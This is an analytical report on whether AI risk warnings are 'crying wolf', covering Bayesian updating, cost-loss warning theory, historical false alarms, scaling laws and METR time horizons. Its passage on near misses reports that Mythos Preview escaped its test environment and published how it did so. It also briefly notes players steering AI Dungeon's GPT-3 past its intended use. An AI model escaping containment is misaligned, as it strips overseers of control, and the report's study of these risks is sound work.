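Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose that someone who warns about AI asserts a chance *p* of disaster at each release, and that a rival view puts the chance at zero. After *n* safe releases:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − p)^n

The odds here are the probability that the warner is right divided by the probability that the rival view is right. A safe release is certain if the rival view is right and has a probability of 1 − p if the warner is right, so each safe release multiplies the odds by 1 − p. The table starts from even odds, or a 50% probability that the warner is right.

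| Safe releases | Warner asserts 2% | Warner asserts 10% | Warner asserts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 35.3% | 4.1% | almost 0% |

Alexander gave the 48.5% figure when discussing whether each new weapon sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Three releases without disaster should nearly destroy trust in someone who put the chance of disaster at 50% each time, but hardly affect trust in someone who put it at 2%.

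New evidence can also outweigh a poor record. After three failed warnings at 50%, the odds are 1 to 8 against the warner. If the warner then produces evidence that is ten times as likely to exist when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 10 to 8 in favour, or about 56%. Mint reasoned roughly this way about Mythos Preview. It recalled the fuss over GPT-2 but still concluded that Dario Amodei "might be right" this time, because the software flaws were severe and rivals such as Google had joined the defensive effort.

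So far the asserted risk has stayed the same from one release to the next, but in the drug example it rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warner puts the risks from five successive models at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

| Release | Risk the warner asserts | Belief in the warner before release | Listener's overall estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0.15% |
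| 3 | 1% | 49.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 49.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 48.9% | 4.9% |

Four safe releases lower the listener's confidence in the warner by about one percentage point, because the warner also gave a 96% chance that all four would be safe. Meanwhile, the listener's estimate of the risk at the next release has grown almost a hundredfold. Someone who judged the risk only by the record of safe releases would be least worried just before the most dangerous release.

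The space shuttle's record before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster was weak evidence that it was safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the disaster, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four missions had returned safely before the disaster. If the engineers were right, a run that long still had a 79% chance of happening, so someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right.

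Better evidence came from the flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, though the designers had expected no erosion. Officials noted that the damage went only a third as deep as a cut that would make a seal fail, and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

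In a count of AI disasters, a release with near misses looks the same as one without any. According to Mint, Mythos Preview escaped from its restricted environment during testing and posted details of how it did so on public websites. No disaster followed, but the episode is still a reason for concern.

### When a probable false alarm is worth giving

A warning can be worth giving even when it will probably turn out to be false. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked this out for Aesop's shepherd. Let C be what it costs the villagers to respond, L the loss if a wolf comes and nobody responds, and p the probability of a wolf. Silence has an expected cost of p × L, while a warning costs C either way. The boy should therefore cry wolf when

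p > C / L

In one cost-loss analysis of the fable of the boy who cried wolf, responding to an alarm costs $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each), and a wolf attack costs $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The ratio of the two is 0.1, so the boy should call out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he always called at just over 10%, nearly nine in ten of his alarms would be false, but the village would still be better off than if he had kept quiet. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

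If the loss from a disaster is a hundred times the cost of responding to an alarm, and responding would prevent the whole loss, it is worth responding to every alarm as long as there are no more than ninety-nine false ones for each real one. If responding would prevent only half the loss, the share of alarms that must be real doubles from 1% to 2%, and the limit falls to forty-nine.

The rule also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose the shepherd's ratio is 1 to 100, because he would lose his livelihood, and his neighbours' is 1 to 10. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he is right to call, but they are right to stay in bed. If he keeps calling, they will learn to ignore him, and may then ignore a call they would have wanted to answer.

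In much of the argument over AI warnings, the parties stand to lose different amounts from a delay and from the harm it might prevent. A campaigner who loses nothing when a company delays a model will want to warn constantly. A company that would lose sales, while other people bear most of the harm, has reason to warn too seldom.

If the possible loss is human extinction, C / L becomes so small that almost any probability above zero justifies a warning. The rule then cannot separate good warnings from bad ones unless someone can estimate very small probabilities. The rule is more useful when the possible loss is limited, as with a wave of computer intrusions.

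### Whether anyone made the failed predictions

The crying-wolf objection assumes that people made definite predictions that failed. Around the end of 2024, a writer who shares the fear of catastrophe looked for such predictions. The writer first checked five published accusations of crying wolf, including an opinion piece in Forbes and a remark by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. None cited a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false.

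The Forbes piece relied instead on calls for action, including the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, and an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. None of the three gave a date for disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be judged wrong until 2043.

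The writer then asked on Twitter for examples. None of the replies contained a specific failed prediction that met the writer's standard, but some contained embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, placed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP in a class that could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted their developers to accept outside audits and to withdraw any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already published Llama 2-70B, which Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than the lower limit. By 2025 the largest training runs probably used a thousand times that limit.

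Another reply accused StopAI, a protest group, of saying that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked sudden extinction and should be deleted. The writer could not confirm this but thought it would be a clear case of crying wolf.

The writer admitted several of the search's weaknesses. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were already sympathetic to AI safety. The standard of proof was high, and no search of this kind can show that a prediction was never made. Still, the result counts against the idea that failed predictions are widespread, since critics had an easy opportunity to produce one.

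Anyone who proposes an expensive precaution against a catastrophe implies a minimum probability that it will happen, so proposing a rule is less distinct from predicting a catastrophe than the writer claimed. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss makes sense only if the chance of that loss is above 1%. A demand to delete every model above 10^23 FLOP implies a far higher probability, because it would destroy many useful models. The proposals are therefore fair evidence about the judgement of the people who made them, even if those people predicted nothing outright.

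### Trains, electricity and the millennium bug

A broader version of the objection is that people have always feared new technology. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, told a conference in 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world, but the history doesn't support this. Some Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains damaged the brain and drove passengers mad. That was a false alarm from credible people, but it was about harm to passengers, not the end of the world.

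Early fears about electricity were partly justified. In 1889 New Yorkers watched John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, die in a tangle of overhead wires that should have carried only a low voltage. Many demanded that the companies bury their cables. Around the same time Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against the dangers of his competitors' alternating current. His case supports the suspicion that businesses use fear for profit, though AI developers, unlike Edison, are warning about their own products.

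The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, caused fears about the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who studied the idea rejected it. AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about the dangers of AI, so the collider is a poor guide to how fears about AI will turn out.

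The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the hardest of these cases to interpret. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Programmers spent years repairing systems, the United Nations backed a centre to coordinate the work, and the United States and Russia cooperated to prevent false signals in their missile-warning systems. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people remember the episode as a panic, but the repairs may have prevented the failures.

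A quiet New Year's Day in 2000 was about equally likely whether the danger was never serious or the repairs removed it, so it can't show which is true. A better test would be to compare organisations that did a great deal of repair work with similar ones that did very little.

The updating formula can allow for prevention if *p* is the risk that remains after precautions. Suppose a release carries a 10% risk and safeguards cut it to 1%. Three safe releases then lower belief in the warner from 50% to 49.2%. If *p* were the original 10%, they would lower it to 42.2%.

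After any release that causes no disaster, people can say their warning prevented one, whether or not it did. The claim is believable only if the precautions were large enough to matter and the people giving the warning said beforehand what those precautions would prevent. The Y2K repairs meet the first condition fairly well, but the staged release of GPT-2 does not, because several groups had copied the model before OpenAI finished releasing it.

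### Warnings that nobody can prove wrong

Alexander's reply defends reasonable warnings against unfair ridicule, but it can also be used to defend bad ones. Someone who says only that disaster might come with the next model can repeat this forever without being proved wrong. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could begin to improve itself and overpower humanity at almost any point, and he declines to say when. He may be right not to, since the timing may be unknowable, but a decade without disaster would then be barely any evidence against his view.

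A prediction with a deadline is still hard to judge if its wording is loose. Amodei has warned that a "swarm" of AI-controlled computers could take over the internet in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. If no such attack happens in that time, his defenders will point to the word "could" when critics call the prediction a failure. A stated probability, such as 5% or 60%, would have allowed people to judge it.

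A warning with both a probability and a deadline eventually loses credibility if no disaster occurs, though most of the loss may come near the deadline. Someone who is 99% sure that a disaster will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely, should still be 98% sure after 500 quiet days and 91% sure after 900, but only about 50% sure after 990.

The warner who forecasts rising risks faces the same test if the schedule continues. If the fifth release, with a forecast risk of 10%, and the next two, with 30% and 60%, all prove safe, belief in the warner drops to 19%. The warner can avoid this drop by moving the 10% to a later model each time a release proves safe, so the schedule needs to be on record before the releases.

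Many people who warn that AI will become catastrophically dangerous have not changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with some of them. Someone who believed the risk was 2% would be right to stay worried after a few quiet years. But someone whose mind no evidence could change would also stay worried, and outsiders can't tell the two apart without numerical estimates of the risk.

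Alexander's reply also depends on the risk rising from one release to the next. In the drug example, it rises because the dose goes up while the patient stays the same. With AI, the people and institutions exposed to the risk also change. Software makers repair flaws, banks tighten their checks, and people learn to distrust a familiar voice on the telephone. Practice against weaker models may leave society better able to cope with stronger ones.

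For some harms, the risk may level off as models improve. Readers found the full GPT-2 only slightly more credible than the version half its size, and once a model can write convincing fake news, a better writer may not make much difference. If so, repeated warnings about fake text resemble Penny's warnings about elections. Warnings about breaking into software are closer to the doctor's, as long as each generation can attack systems that the last one could not. Continued warnings can therefore be justified for one of these harms but not the other.

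It is also hard to know when to count a release as safe. According to Jack Clark, the misuses that OpenAI had listed for GPT-2 mostly came years later, so someone who made a final judgment in 2020 would have concluded that OpenAI's forecast was wrong.

### What false alarms do to listeners

People may lose trust faster than they should under the formula. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads on successive nights. Each volunteer saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a decision aid, and paid a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. The rate of false alarms differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If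 Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate.

An adviser who almost never gives a false alarm usually manages this by staying silent in doubtful cases, and some of those cases turn out to be real dangers. An AI developer that had never raised a false alarm would probably be missing dangers too.

The experiment is only a rough guide to AI. The volunteers could learn how useful the advice was because they saw many nights in a row, including nights when the roads froze, but nobody has had that experience with AI catastrophes.

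How people explain a false alarm also affects their response to later ones. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, distinguishes a single false alarm from a series. If people understand why one alarm was false, they usually respond just as well to the next, and information given afterwards can make them more willing to accept even repeated ones. Still, people take less protective action over time against hazards with a high share of false alarms. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the effect, similarly warns that reluctance to evacuate can cost lives.

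A forecaster could respond by warning less often. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that people are more likely to act on warnings if they are issued only at high probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58% when a precaution costs far less than the loss it could prevent. Britain's weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

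This strategy helps little with rare disasters. When high-probability forecasts were rare and listeners were very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because forecasts strong enough to persuade those listeners almost never occurred. AI catastrophe, if it is possible, probably resembles those cases more than ordinary bad weather. People who wait until they are nearly certain may stay credible but never get the chance to give a warning.

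Some people still listen to warnings about AI after repeated alarms. Tom's Hardware describes new warnings in 2026 from OpenAI and Anthropic employees about unreleased models, and a congresswoman's call to ban artificial superintelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, called such fears a distraction in the same period. One round of reactions can't show whether trust is rising or falling, but it fits poorly with the idea that the public stops listening to a group after one false alarm.

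### Stated probabilities and scored records

The usual proposed remedy for these problems is for people who warn to state a probability and for others to track how accurate the warnings are. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, retells Aesop with a boy who gives the odds each time. The villagers treat two quiet days as proof that he is an alarmist, and on the third day the wolf eats them. By Roulston and Smith's figures, the villagers would have been right to stay in bed at 5% if only sheep were at risk, but they were wrong in the parable because their own lives were at stake.

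The example shows why a probability is more useful than a bare alarm. The boy can say how likely he thinks a wolf is, and each villager can weigh that against what they stand to lose. Roulston and Smith recommend probabilities for this reason, since a forecaster who only says "act" has to guess what other people stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and the quality of decisions. Bolton and Katok (2018) note in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* that earlier studies also found better decisions when people saw probabilities, though not the best possible ones, because people have a limited ability to use numerical information about risk.

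Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* objects that nobody can base a probability of human extinction on past records, as weather forecasters do with thousands of past days, and that a figure such as 10% makes guesswork look like mathematics. Little evidence does support these figures. But a company that releases a model, or a government that decides not to regulate it, is also acting on a guess about the risk, and writing the guess down at least lets other people challenge it.

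Scoring forecasters on their warnings may take longer than supporters of the idea expect. If someone issues 150 independent warnings, each correctly giving a harm a 2% chance, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the harms will occur. No developer releases enough major models for a record of that length. Forecasters could build a record sooner by making many dated predictions about smaller harms, such as whether criminals will use a model in a particular kind of attack within a year. Good results would be a reason to take a forecaster seriously, although someone who predicts computer crime well could still be wrong about extinction.

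## What scaling experiments predict about the next model

Before an expensive training run, or soon after it starts, AI developers predict how well the finished model will guess text it has not seen, and they can check the forecast within months. They use a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Scaling laws are good evidence that larger training runs will produce better predictors of text, but much weaker evidence about which skills the next model will have.

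### How researchers find a scaling law

A language model reads and generates text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

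Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the best results at each level of compute lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a *power law*:

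L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers divide text into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Researchers extend the line to predict the loss of a larger run.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 5% to about 7%. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 2.38. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute.

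Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The formula predicts the result of a larger run, but not whether anyone will pay for it.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

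L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the third is the extra loss from limited training, which shrinks as D grows.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original Chinchilla team's fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Ten times the compute, divided equally between size and data, lowers the loss to about 1.92. The total falls by less than 3%, but the part that scaling can reduce shrinks by a third.

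The correction also raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. The model just described is about 0.23 above the floor under the original fit and 0.16 above it under the corrected one. So researchers can agree fairly well about the effect of the next tenfold increase and still disagree about how much improvement is left.

Better training methods can also shift the whole scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla clearly performed better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical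 model because different training conditions give different slopes.

### How far ahead these forecasts have worked

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reports that the prediction was very accurate.

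OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One test asked models to judge from the odds whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, which suggested that GPT-4 would do poorly, but it did very well.

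A company can choose which of its forecasts to publish, so independent tests are useful. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to fifty times the compute. The errors grew as the difference in compute increased, so OpenAI's accuracy over a 10,000-fold difference may be unusual.

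### Why developers cannot list a new model's skills in advance

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, argued that overall loss is predictable while particular skills can appear abruptly. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were among the coauthors.

When tested on three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Anyone who extrapolated from the small versions would have expected the largest one to fail.

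The loss can fall smoothly even when a model's arithmetic improves suddenly, because arithmetic is a tiny part of the text the model learns to predict. A large change in one skill barely moves the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

A harmful skill could appear the same way addition did, so developers can't write a complete list of a model's abilities before they train it. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws.

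Even a finished model can behave in unexpected ways, because nobody can test every request. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

Ganguli and colleagues thought predictable improvement would encourage investment, since a company can be fairly confident that a larger model will be better overall before paying for it. The company will then build models whose particular skills it can't foresee. This supports a moderate version of the recurrence claim, that new models will sometimes have alarming new skills, but gives no reason to expect such skills in every generation.

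### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an *emergent ability* as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In the dozens of examples it collected, performance stayed near the level of guessing and then rose sharply.

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance when given only one worked example. Its developers suspected the network's design was at fault. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and was trained with about eight times the compute, did better than chance. A model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that its successor will fail too, even when experts have a plausible explanation for the failure.

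The amount of compute needed for an ability to appear can change. Wei and colleagues describe a way of training models to follow instructions that made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. If a regulator set a compute limit just below the point where a dangerous skill first appeared, later models could still acquire that skill below the limit.

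Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a skill can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score makes it appear to jump. They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^20.

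| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |

The improvement from 80% to 85% per step adds less than 3 percentage points to success on the whole task, while the slightly smaller improvement from 95% to 99% adds 46. Someone who sees only the right-hand column could think a new ability had appeared near the end, although accuracy per step had been rising all along. Real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which would make their success rates higher than these.

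Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that loss was improving on six tasks even where small models scored no better than chance, which fits the idea of hidden progress. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long chain of correct steps.

Later experiments suggest that the choice of scoring method only partly explains why abilities seem to emerge suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by how much probability they gave to the right answer, which can register small gains. Performance on two large sets of exam questions still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level.

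*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance can also affect how well a model performs. The study trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training, and tested them on longer sums than those they had learned from. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. For skills like this, one training run may mislead a developer about what the next run of the same size will produce.

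*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It will choose correctly if the other three options get 28%, 25% and 17%, but not if one of them gets 45%. To predict the score, a researcher must predict both how much probability the right answer will get and how the rest will be divided among the wrong ones.

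### Smooth curves from many models

When only five models cover a huge range of compute, even a smooth curve can look like a jump. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided the cost of training more models by using 77 that were already public.

Ruan and his co-authors first collected language models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that three summary numbers captured about 97% of the variation. One of them, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, relies on a similar regularity. Ruan's team then fitted S-shaped curves relating the three numbers to success on harder tasks. They generally fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with the least compute and checked them against the other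 30.

On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves were smooth. Results from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where scores would rise steeply. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions held up well, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

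There is less evidence on *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many rounds of action. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's score on two agent benchmarks from weaker models. However, they held back only the top tenth of models to test their predictions, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

The method could predict a harmful skill early, but only if someone has written a test for it and some existing models score above zero. Because the method predicts one ability from others, a forecast for a future model also requires an estimate of that model's general capability.

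### How gradual progress can reach users suddenly

Users don't see the smooth curve, because developers release only some of the models along it. If one public model gets 90% of steps right and the next gets 97%, users see success on the 20-step task go from 12% to 54% on release day, though the developer may have seen models in between.

Many attacks resemble the 20-step task, since a criminal gains little from a break-in that fails at the last step. At 80% accuracy per step, an attacker would need about 87 attempts on average to succeed once. At 99%, one or two would usually be enough. If failed attempts alert the defenders, the weaker model is nearly useless and the stronger one is a new threat. But if attackers can easily retry unnoticed, the weaker model is already dangerous and the stronger one changes less.

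Testers can get an earlier warning by scoring the separate steps of an attack. If accuracy per step rose from 80% to 90%, a tester who counted only complete attacks would see a success rate of 12% and might miss how close the model was to being reliable.

### Generations that are not simply larger training runs

Most of these results are about *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and about models from before 2025. Much of the recent progress comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also let models do more computation before answering. Scaling laws for pretraining don't cover either of these methods.

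Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. At that rate, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. But Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Bengio and colleagues also report.

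Epoch AI's explanation is that *post-training*, the work done on a model after pretraining, had become a better use of money. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In Epoch AI's rough example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. New reasoning methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost.

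This is an estimate, because OpenAI had not published the compute figures, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether to count a large model's compute when it generates training material for a smaller one.

If the estimate is right, slower growth in training compute need not slow the growth of capability. By Epoch AI's count, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs grew much faster over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models.

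Developers may not be able to keep improving models with only small increases in total compute, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and each further increase would then take up a large part of the total compute budget. In September 2025, about a year before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

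*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. A new model may therefore have fewer parameters than the one it replaces and still be better.

### Forecasting the results of reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to look for scaling laws in reinforcement learning as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

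R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to a value they found for their best method, doubling the compute from M takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain. Doubling the compute again takes the model to 94%.

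A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of task.

Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods have different performance ceilings. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at low compute fell behind at high compute. A flattening curve may therefore mean only that one method is nearing its ceiling.

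Researchers have had some success using small models to predict a larger model's progress in mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the progress of one with 72 billion. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, but this advantage levelled off as size increased.

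Scaling laws may not exist for every kind of task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by acting, so the data change as it improves, unlike the fixed text used in pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, argues that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary environments.

The reliability of extrapolation depends on the subject matter for language models too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations were highly reliable for mathematics at up to twice the compute, but varied more for coding and planning. Breaking into computer systems takes both coding and planning, so developers can't yet rely on extrapolations to predict how good their next model will be at it.

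## Measured growth in capability from model to model

Scaling laws don't predict which skills a new model will have, so researchers have to test each model after training to find out how much better it is. A single benchmark is poor for comparing models released years apart, because the early ones fail nearly all of it or the late ones pass nearly all of it. Two measures cover a longer period. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, and Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score.

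### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate.

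Next, the model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The suite has about 230 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, relating success to the logarithm of human time. The formula that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

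P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50% whatever the value of β. Fitting the curve finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

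A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the task several times faster than people do. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

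METR compares models with human testers who had no earlier knowledge of the project, so an employee who knew the code would often be faster than they were. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much paid work lacks.

### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

METR changed its method twice in early 2026. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a penalty term in the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so figures from the two columns below don't belong on one trend line. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

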